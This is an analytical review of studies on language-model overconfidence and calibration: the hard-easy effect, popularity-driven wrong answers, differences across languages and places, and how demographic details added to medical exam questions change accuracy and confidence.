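| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

(In HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it is the same for every model.)

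Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. In language models, difficulty must be judged relative to the model being tested. On the same 86 logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with 86% confidence, while its reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time with 82% confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points and o3 was underconfident by 15, although their confidence was almost the same.

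The five tests differ in more than difficulty. The models were more confident on true-or-false trivia than on the reading questions, although they did worse on the trivia. This may be because the true-or-false prompt asked for a single confidence, while the multiple-choice prompts asked for a probability for every option.

Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, a task in which only the difficulty varies. The model learns a person's sex and the age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the correct probability. If the person has reached age $a$ and the model guesses $k$ with an allowed error of $r$ years, the probability of success is

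$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The product is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest $p$ that any guess could achieve.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. When it had to be within 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.56.

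This average combines very different models. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's gap against difficulty. A slope of 0 means the gap does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with the width of the target. The slope was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60 for GPT-4o and only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 0.73 for the six models classed as chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all the models guessed ages about equally well, so the differences in slope came from their confidence.

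Some reasoning models may have recalled the life tables from memory. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 50% of o3's. Recall cannot explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 showed strong evidence of it in less than 1% of their replies and still had slopes of only 0.18 and 0.33. LifeEval is also a single, rather unusual task, closer to estimating a probability than to recalling a fact.

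### Is the hard-easy effect a statistical artefact?

A perfectly calibrated model can show the same pattern. Suppose half of its questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance, but the model classifies a question correctly only three times out of four. It will get $0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%$ of the questions it classifies as easy right, and 60% of those it classifies as hard. If it reports those figures as its confidence, it is calibrated. Yet its average confidence is 75% on the questions that are actually easy and 65% on those that are actually hard, so it is underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones.

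Michael and colleagues consider noise of this kind the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. The limits of the probability scale can add to the effect, because when the true probability is 10%, confidence can be at most 10 points too low but up to 90 points too high.

The objection weakens the claim that models have a special bias on hard questions. The errors can still cause harm, because someone who asks mostly hard questions will get overconfident answers. In the example, the model has no calibration loss but does have grouping loss.

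Noise does not explain everything in the data either. The calibrated model in the example has an average gap of zero, while the tested models were overconfident by 9 points overall. LifeEval questions also state how close the guess must be, which makes their difficulty easy to see. A model that reports about 80% confidence for both a one-year and a twenty-year target is not using that information.

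Newer models are still overconfident on hard tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks in eight domains, including mathematics, science and coding. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the hard ones from tests that current models often fail. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, its ability and the effort required, among other things, from 1 to 10. The signed gap for confidence was positive almost everywhere. It shrank on standard tasks as models grew larger, but remained substantial on hard tasks even in large models.

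Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted the ratings into estimated probabilities. A confidence of 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right, so the size of the gap depends partly on that conversion. The comparison between standard and hard tasks depends less on the conversion, because the models used the same scale for both.

Among the ratings, high reported effort was generally the best sign that an answer was wrong, especially on tasks that required reasoning. On tasks that relied mostly on recalling facts, confidence and ability were more often the best predictors. Wrong answers were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on those requiring several steps of reasoning.

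### People and models on the same problems

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that models were much more overconfident than people on the same kind of problem. They generated thousands of yes-or-no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata. The questions required reasoning and were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, so the results may not hold for plain recall.

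Online participants got 66% of the questions right and reported 70% confidence, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The five models were overconfident by 22 to 59 points. Their average confidence ranged from 86% to 95%, and their accuracy from 35% for GPT-3.5 to 73% for OpenAI's o1. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so GPT-3.5 must have been making systematic errors. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as the participants, at 63%, but reported 94% confidence.

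The participants used the confidence scale differently from GPT-4o. They reported a confidence of exactly 50%, meaning they were guessing, for about 35% of their answers, and they were right on 54% of those. When they reported 100%, they were right 81% of the time, so they too were overconfident when they felt certain. For GPT-4o, a fitted line gives an accuracy of 80% at 100% confidence but only about 54% at 90% confidence, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 20 to 36 points as its confidence fell.

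Sun and colleagues interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves. A less psychological explanation is that GPT-4o's confidence varied little, with a standard deviation of only 5 points, so a small drop in confidence can accompany a large fall in accuracy. Readers could learn to treat its "90%" as a warning, but few would know to do so. Confidence is also a weak guide to single answers, since it explained only 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right.

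In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama-3.1-8B, and could then revise their answer and their confidence. Some also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by about 6 to 7 points, compared with a group that revised its answers without help. Their confidence rose even more, so their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence.

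When the model's confidence was below 90%, its answers raised participants' overconfidence by 13 to 16 points without making them more accurate. When its confidence was higher, accuracy rose by 10 to 13 points and overconfidence changed little. Most of the effect came from participants who had been unsure of their own answers. They gained the most accuracy, but those who also saw the model's confidence became overconfident by a further 14 points.

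### Famous subjects and famous answers

Chen and colleagues found that Mistral and LLaMA were more overconfident about obscure subjects. This appears compatible with the findings of a study of wrong answers. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models lack the correct answer, they tend to give a more famous one with high confidence.

The researchers asked six chat-tuned models who directed a film, who performed a song, or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the fame of a film, person or city as the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. They also counted the Wikipedia pages on which the subject of the question and the answer appear together.

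Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more famous than the right ones. The tendency was clearest for birthplaces, where the median wrong city had 186 language editions and the median right one had 75. Only 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct, so ChatGPT kept naming the same well-known cities. For songs, the median was 39 editions for wrong answers and 31.5 for right ones. The order reversed for films, where the median wrong director had 5 editions and the median right one had 21.

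Confidence in wrong answers was more closely related to how often the subject and the answer appear together. For example, a model asked for a film's director may name its producer, who is also connected to the film. Ni and colleagues measured this relationship with partial rank correlations, which control for their other popularity measures. For wrong answers, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. They were near zero for basketball players (−0.10 to 0.04), probably because players and their birthplaces seldom appear on the same page. The relationship was no weaker in larger versions of Qwen2.5 than in smaller ones.

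Ni and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the three popularity measures. On new questions, this lowered the average ECE from 0.356 to 0.050 and the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254.

Popularity contributed little to the lower ECE, however, since the same network achieved 0.052 using the original confidence alone. Popularity did improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. Adding the number of joint appearances raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123. Joint appearances help because right answers usually have many more of them than wrong answers do, even though wrong answers with more joint appearances also tend to get higher confidence.

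The findings on obscure subjects and famous answers are compatible, because one concerns the subject of the question and the other concerns the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked who directed a film, the film's fame had a partial correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, but only 0.05 with confidence in wrong answers. The model was wrong more often about obscure films, but hardly any less confident in those errors. The fame of the director it named had a correlation of 0.31 with confidence in wrong answers. The fame of the true director had almost no relation to accuracy.

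If someone asks who directed a little-known film, the film's obscurity makes the model more likely to answer wrongly, and if it names a celebrated director, that director's fame may raise its confidence in the error. The effect of the director's fame is less consistent across models. Once joint appearances were taken into account, ChatGPT was slightly less confident in wrong answers that named more famous directors. The correlations also cannot prove that fame causes the confidence, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

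### A second test with planted options

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied the fame of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. They built six versions of 12,210 questions, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and fixed rules selected three of them for each version. In the "popular trap" version, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one, while in the reverse version all three are less famous.

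When 22 open models chose very famous options, their accuracy reportedly fell to 3.5% while their confidence stayed at 52%. The design of the trap questions largely explains the drop in accuracy, because their most famous options are always wrong and any model that chooses them must do badly, whatever its reason. The design also largely explains the strong negative correlation between the fame of the chosen option and its correctness.

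Average accuracy was 43.8% in the trap, 42.5% when the wrong options were chosen at random and 43.3% in the reverse version. If famous wrong options attracted the models, accuracy should have been lower in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. They point out that 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version. Since average accuracy was about equal in these two versions, a similar number of answers must have been wrong in the reverse version and right in the trap.

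Average confidence was 53% for choices of low fame, 57% for medium and 52% for high. Confidence did not rise with fame, whereas it did for most of the models that Ni and colleagues tested on films. It also did not fall when the famous choice was wrong, so the experiment fits the flat-confidence argument better than the idea that fame itself inflates confidence. However, choosing from four supplied names is a different task from producing one.

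Abdallah and colleagues also tested several commercial models, and their accuracy did fall in the trap, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But the reported figures are inconsistent. Sonnet reportedly chose one of the two most famous options 50.5% of the time in the trap, where both are always wrong. Its right answers and these wrong ones would then make up 109% of its answers, which is impossible. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini have the same problem. The researchers also recorded only which options these models chose, not how confident they were.

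### What is known about more recent models

Recent models are sometimes underconfident. Michael and colleagues found that o3 was underconfident on four of the five standard tests, by 3 points on trivia, 15 on both science questions and logic puzzles, and 22 on reading. Newer versions can also be more overconfident than older ones. When judging supplied answers in HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 8 points and its successor, Sonnet 4, by 44.

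Overconfidence looks worse on open factual recall. In Ghosh and Panday's TriviaQA results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were all overconfident by 40 to 42 points. The true gaps are smaller if the grading also rejected some of these models' correct answers, as it may have done with Kimi K2.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the newest commercial models in these comparisons, GPT 5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. They collected ratings and also let the models decline to answer the hard tasks. The table shows the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

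| Model | Must answer every question | May decline | May decline, after considering confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 32.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.2% |

Claude benefited most, especially when the prompt told it to consider its chances first. Gemini gained almost nothing because it identified so few of the questions it was likely to get wrong. Its ratings before answering gave some indication of which questions these were, but it seldom acted on them.

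These results measure how often models decline to answer, not how confident they are, so two models with the same figures could still differ widely in overconfidence. None of these studies includes a leading model released in the second half of 2026.

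## Overconfidence by place and language

The language of a question can vary independently of the place it is about. Someone in Nashik, India, might ask a chat model a general question in Marathi, the main language of the region, or ask about local politics in English. Chen and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so the nationality differences they found for Mistral and LLaMA concern place. Most other studies vary only the language, by translating the same general questions.

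### Marathi questions, translated and local

*Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (Kale, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. Kale gave 750 TriviaQA questions, in English and in a Marathi machine translation that two native speakers spot-checked, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three native speakers also wrote 201 local questions based on Marathi news reports. For each question, the model first estimated its chance of answering correctly, then answered, then saw its answer and estimated again. The table shows the ECE.

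| Model | Confidence given | Trivia in English | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. Claude's ECE rose by about 0.05, which is small compared with the rise on local questions but not with its English ECE of 0.07. Kale also translated 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles, which changed the ECE by between −0.016 and +0.040.

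When the models stated their confidence before answering, GPT-5.4's calibration error was twice as large on the local questions as on the translated trivia, and Claude's was three times as large. Both sets were in Marathi, so language cannot explain the difference. Confidence stated before answering also barely distinguished the local questions each model would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude.

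Kale gives no intervals for the local figures. Based on those for the English trivia, 201 questions should give a margin of error of roughly ±0.05 or a little more. ECE is also biased upward in small samples, which could add a few hundredths. The increases before answering are much too large for either to explain, but GPT-5.4's increase after answering, from 0.194 to 0.287, is less certain.

Kale does not report accuracy or average confidence on the local questions, so the ECE doesn't show whether the error was overconfidence or underconfidence. GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterward. Both confidence estimates concern the same answer, so only the model's confidence can have changed. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from across the study, confidence generally fell after answering. If it also fell on the local questions, the first estimates must have been too high.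 Overconfidence is therefore likely, but the published figures don't prove it.

More seriously, the local questions differ from the trivia in obscurity and grading as well as place. One asks where in Nashik a tribunal halted tree felling in 2022, and another asks which city a regional party leader was touring in 2023. Models might do just as badly if asked which town an American state legislator visited that year. If the party leader toured several cities, more than one answer could also be correct. Native speakers graded the local answers by hand and gave partial credit, whereas the trivia answers only had to match a reference. Kale acknowledges that locality alone may not account for the gap. Separating the effect of place from that of obscurity would require questions about equally minor news from, say, Ohio.

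### Open models in fifteen languages

Earlier studies had mostly found worse calibration outside English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which calibration errors were larger in languages with little training text and in those least like English.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, found the same for most of the open models they tested. They gave eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 MMLU questions in each of 15 languages, using human translations, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.046 in English and averaged 0.231 in the other languages. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.239 and 0.342.

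These ECE figures may give nearly empty bins the same weight as full ones. With the usual weighting by bin size, the ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. Mistral's Brier score in Hindi was 0.062, so its ECE could be at most 0.25, but the reported value is 0.398. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, doesn't depend on bins.

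| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 46.1% | −6 |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | −10 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −11 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | −8 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −1 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2 |

Llama was mostly underconfident outside English, even though its calibration was worse there. Some of this underconfidence may come from the answer format. If the probabilities of the four answer letters sum to 1, the largest is at least 25%. Llama's average confidence in Japanese was 24%, so some of its probability must have gone to other tokens. A model that strongly favors one answer can still get a low confidence score on this measure if it might begin its reply with something other than the letter.

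Other models were overconfident instead. Aya, a model built for many languages, had an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49% across the languages, a gap of about 28 points. It was overconfident in English too.

Mistral's average outside English is close to meaningless because it includes languages in which the model scored far below chance. It got 0.1% of the questions right in Bengali and 1.6% in Hindi, where guessing would give about 25%, so it was probably not choosing one of the letters at all. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance. Mistral's results in the six other languages where it was clearly above chance (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian) were nearly the same as in English. Its ECE averaged 0.249 in those languages and 0.239 in English, and its Brier scores were 0.283 and 0.280.

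### Flat confidence in every language

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently on open questions. Zhou and colleagues asked it 500 factual questions in each of seven languages and had it rate its confidence from 1 to 9. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. It answered 52% correctly in English, 43% in German, 26% in Russian and 18% in Japanese. The ECE rose as accuracy fell, from 0.27 in English to 0.56 in Japanese.

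As with the SimpleQA results, average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, assuming the usual weighting of bins. That limit is 79% in English and 71% to 76% in the other six languages. When confidence is measured as the average token probability of the answer, the limit is 64% to 69% in all seven. Llama was apparently about as confident in Japanese as in English but got barely a third as many answers right. Confidence also changed little between easy and hard questions. Here, language affects overconfidence mainly by lowering accuracy.

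This may also explain why translation barely changed calibration in the Marathi study. If GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer nearly as accurately in Marathi as in English, keeping the same confidence in both languages would leave their calibration nearly unchanged. Kale doesn't report accuracy on the translated trivia, so this is a guess, but it fits the comparison of two Qwen models. Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29 languages, had an ECE 0.055 higher in other languages than in English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the difference was 0.016, within the margin of error.

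Differences in accuracy may not fully explain why calibration varies by language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in seven languages, using multiple-choice questions that required no knowledge of a particular culture or region, so place stayed constant. Averaged over models and confidence methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi, but not significantly better than in French. Language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. However, their averages combine base and chat-tuned models and use the ECE, so they don't establish that chat-tuned models are more overconfident outside English.

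The size of the language effect also depended on how Terranova and colleagues measured confidence. Letter probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among ten replies, then phrases, then percentages. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they rescaled the letter probabilities to sum to 1, which removes the problem of probability going to other tokens. (They also found that chat tuning generally improved the calibration of stated confidence, the opposite of what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. They attribute this to tuned models being better at following the instructions for reporting it.)

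### The same certainty in different words

The language of a question can change how confidently a model words its answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 MMLU questions in five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. Its accuracy was similar in Mandarin (76%) and Japanese (77%), so the difference in wording did not reflect a difference in accuracy.

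Linguists have described similar habits among human speakers, and the prompts contained example phrases collected from speakers of each language, so GPT-4o may have been following the conventions of each language. If Japanese readers expect more hedging and discount it, a hedged answer in Japanese could convey as much certainty as a plainer one in English.

Rathi and colleagues found some evidence that readers do this. They showed bilingual participants the beginnings of answers to difficult geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the model or look up the answer. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese.

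The same problem affects anyone who converts phrases into numbers. Terranova and colleagues asked 7 to 10 people per language how confident a model seemed in each of 80 answers. For the most confident answers, Japanese speakers gave lower ratings than speakers of any other language in the study. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so the gap may reflect differences in the strength of the phrases as well as in how people interpreted them. Either way, a scale based on English phrases could make a model look too confident or too cautious in another language.

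Rathi and colleagues also report an "overconfidence rate", the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o it was 11% in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. This rate differs from the overconfidence gap because it leaves out every answer with weaker wording. It also tends to rise when accuracy falls, regardless of confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, 77% of strongly worded answers in German were wrong, the same share as for all its German answers, so strong wording gave no indication of which answers were right.

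### Regional varieties of Chinese

Differences can also appear within what most benchmarks treat as one language. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,607 multiple-choice questions about Chinese expressions used in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, the Chinese words for "kick a ball" can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model that knows only the usual meaning will misread someone who says they enjoyed a cup of "kick a ball" as a child.

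Eleven models averaged 61% on questions from Taiwan, 58% on those from mainland China, 54% for Malaysia, 39% for Hong Kong and 32% for Singapore. People scored between 78% and 86% in every region. Language and place vary together in these questions, since knowing a local expression often means knowing something about local life.

Zheng and colleagues report calibration in detail for one model, GLM-4-32B. Using the probability of each possible answer, they found an ECE of 0.66 for Singapore and 0.21 for Hong Kong. Raising the temperature to 2 lowered the ECE to 0.07 for Hong Kong, but it remained large for Singapore, at 0.42. The error shrank in every region as the probabilities became less extreme, so it is reasonably clear that GLM was overconfident here.

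Lower accuracy may explain part of this regional difference. GLM got 39.8% of the questions right for both places in the main test, but a model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most about 60 points. Its ECE of 0.66 on Singapore therefore suggests that its accuracy there was below 39.8% in the calibration test, which scored answers differently. Without the accuracies from that test, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from confidence. The questions are also about the meaning of local expressions, and a model might do better on facts about Singapore asked in standard Chinese.

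### Where knowledge is thinner

Some studies compare models' accuracy on questions about different places but do not measure overconfidence. A model that was equally confident about every place would be most overconfident about those where its accuracy was lowest.

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) asked three models whether news statements were true, false or unclear. It used 100 statements from each of six regions, half of them false. The study grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the "Global North", and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the "Global South". The table shows the models' accuracy when they saw only the statement.

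| Model | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 75.3% |

When the models also received the article that settled the question, accuracy was at least 97% in every region. The gap therefore seems to come from missing factual knowledge rather than difficulty interpreting the statements.

Coelho and colleagues counted "unclear" as a wrong answer, so their figures are a poor guide to overconfidence. GPT-4o failed on 210 of the 600 statements, answering "unclear" on 184 and giving a definite wrong verdict on only 26. LLaMA failed on 107, but gave a definite wrong verdict on 100 of them. LLaMA was more accurate, but a reader worried about confident errors might prefer GPT-4o.

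Models' knowledge also varies between places that share a language. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models from 2024 which law applied to 100 everyday legal problems, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two lawyers checked the models' summaries against the actual laws and found errors in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. For Sydney, the models did better on national law than on state law. Errors appeared in 39% of the responses that cited Australia's Fair Work Act and in all 32 responses that cited the New South Wales tenancy act.

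Curran and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and evaluated the most common one. The more often the same response appeared, the less likely it was to contain an error, with a rank correlation of −0.89. Repeated sampling could therefore warn users about some of these mistakes. But the researchers did not compare agreement with accuracy separately for each city, so it is unknown whether eight matching responses out of ten are as reliable for a tenant in Sydney as for one in Los Angeles.

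## Experiments that change only a demographic detail

The local Marathi questions may have been harder than the trivia, so either difficulty or place could explain their larger calibration errors. Researchers can hold difficulty constant by asking the same question twice and changing only a demographic detail about a person. This also makes the comparison more precise, because each question serves as its own control.

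Not every changed answer is due to the demographic detail. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added six descriptions of the patient to 150 medical exam questions, combining male or female with White, Black or Hispanic. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from the answer to the original question. That share includes changes caused by ordinary randomness and by adding any description at all. If a question did not open with an age, the description also made the patient 45 years old, even when the case concerned a newborn. Purkayastha and colleagues therefore call the experiment a stress test rather than a clean causal comparison.

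Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, varied the user instead of the patient and included a control for randomness. They asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, describing the user as each of 100 different Americans. In the control, they used one description 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, replies were less similar in meaning across different users than for the same user. When they compared the organisations and other named entities mentioned, this was true of only 14 models, about what chance would produce. The control is a weak baseline because it covered only one topic. Neither study measured confidence.

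### One added sentence about the patient

Testoni and Calixto measured both accuracy and confidence, and controlled for the effect of adding text to the questions. They inserted "The patient identifies as homosexual" into one copy of each exam question and "The patient identifies as heterosexual" into another. Other copies described the patient as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or gave both a sexual orientation and a religion. These groups describe the patient in the question, not the user.

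Nine models answered 2,364 questions about adult patients. The main set left out psychiatry and any question that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion. Confidence was estimated from the spread of ten replies to each question. The table shows results for four of the models, with the overconfidence gap calculated from the published accuracy and confidence.

| Model | Orientation added | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points | Brier score |
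|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 84.3% | 85.9% | +1.6 | 0.08 |
| | Heterosexual | 82.6% | 84.9% | +2.4 | 13.6% worse |
| | Homosexual | 81.4% | 83.3% | +1.9 | 29.3% worse |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | None | 77.4% | 74.9% | −2.5 | 0.10 |
| | Heterosexual | 74.8% | 72.9% | −1.9 | 13.5% worse |
| | Homosexual | 70.2% | 69.4% | −0.8 | 32.0% worse |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 78.4% | 91.5% | +13.1 | 0.12 |
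| | Heterosexual | 77.0% | 91.6% | +14.6 | 9.0% worse |
| | Homosexual | 75.4% | 91.4% | +16.0 | 10.8% worse |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 89.2% | 92.7% | +3.5 | 0.07 |
| | Heterosexual | 88.4% | 91.9% | +3.5 | 1.6% better |
| | Homosexual | 87.9% | 91.4% | +3.5 | 6.0% worse |

The "homosexual" sentence lowered accuracy in all nine models, significantly in seven. The "heterosexual" sentence lowered it in eight, but always by less. OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama adapted to medicine, lost the most accuracy, 7.2 points with "homosexual" and 2.7 with "heterosexual", so about 4.6 points of the loss cannot be explained by the addition of a sentence alone.

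The religious labels had smaller and less regular effects. Only 8 of the 27 combinations of "homosexual" with a religious label harmed accuracy more than the two separate effects added together, although Testoni and Calixto write that combining orientation and religion often does this. In OpenBioLLM, all three combinations did less harm than "homosexual" alone.

### Worse scores without more overconfidence

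Overconfidence grew very little, although Testoni and Calixto describe the results as a "calibration crisis". In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap rose from 1.6 points to 1.9 with "homosexual" and to 2.4 with "heterosexual". Across all nine models, changes in the gap ranged from a fall of 1.0 point to a rise of 2.9. The average rise was 0.5 points with "homosexual" and 0.3 with "heterosexual". If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong when a sentence is added, chance alone can move accuracy by about 1.3 points either way, which is enough to explain most of these changes.

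The Brier score worsened much more clearly because it depends on how many mistakes a model makes as well as on its calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. With Llama's accuracy of 84.3%, its Brier score would be 0.132. If its accuracy and confidence both fell to 81.4%, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its score would rise by 0.019 to 0.151. Llama's actual score rose by about 0.023, which is a large percentage increase because it started at only 0.08. The additional mistakes could therefore account for most of the increase.

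Confidence also became a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. With "homosexual" added, the AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.838 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.901 to 0.869 in OpenBioLLM. Calibration worsened somewhat, with the ECE rising by almost 2 points in both models.

GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest case of growing overconfidence. It made more mistakes when the patient was described as homosexual, but its confidence stayed at about 91%. If a hospital sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor for review, it would probably catch few of the additional errors. Llama's confidence fell by almost as much as its accuracy, so the same policy would at least send more of its answers to a doctor.

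The size of GPT-4.1-mini's gap is less certain than its increase. The accuracy figures use one randomly chosen reply per question and count an unreadable answer as wrong. On 6% of the questions, fewer than half of this model's ten replies contained a readable answer. The ECE instead uses the most common of the ten answers, and it was 9.8 points for the original questions and 11.3 with "homosexual". The gap can't exceed the ECE, so for the most common answers it must be smaller than the 13 and 16 points in the table. Unreadable replies were about equally common in every version of the questions, so they are unlikely to explain the 3-point increase.

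### The same questions without answer options

Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options and had three models write their own answers, to check whether the effect depended on multiple choice. With "homosexual" added, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for GPT-5.1, 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B. All three drops were statistically significant.

GPT-5.1's gap grew from 20.9 points to 22.4, whereas with "heterosexual" it shrank to 19.7. The same model's gap was only 3.5 points on the multiple-choice questions, so removing the answer options had a far larger effect than either label. Some of that difference may come from the grading. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the written answers and agreed with a doctor on 89% of the 82 answers the doctor checked.

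A model's Brier score can improve even when the model gets worse at answering. On the open questions, Llama-3.1-8B was far too confident, with 71% confidence and 37% accuracy. Adding "homosexual" lowered both by nearly 4 points, but the Brier score improved by 3.3%.

### When the detail carries medical information

These results show bias only if the added sentence should have made no difference. Doctors ask about patients' sexual history because it can change the odds of some diseases. Most details in an exam question are there for a reason, so a separate sentence about sexual orientation just before the final question looks like a clue, but the official answer was written without it. If the sentence makes another diagnosis more likely, lower confidence in the official answer may be reasonable. Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that some identity details may be statistically associated with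 particular conditions, and they did not separate this effect from bias.

Additional tests give some support to the idea that models treated the sentence as a clue. Moving the words into the opening description of the patient cut the accuracy loss by about half, from 7.2 points to 3.5 in OpenBioLLM and from 2.9 to 1.4 in Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" made much less difference, with losses of 6.4 and 3.1 points respectively.

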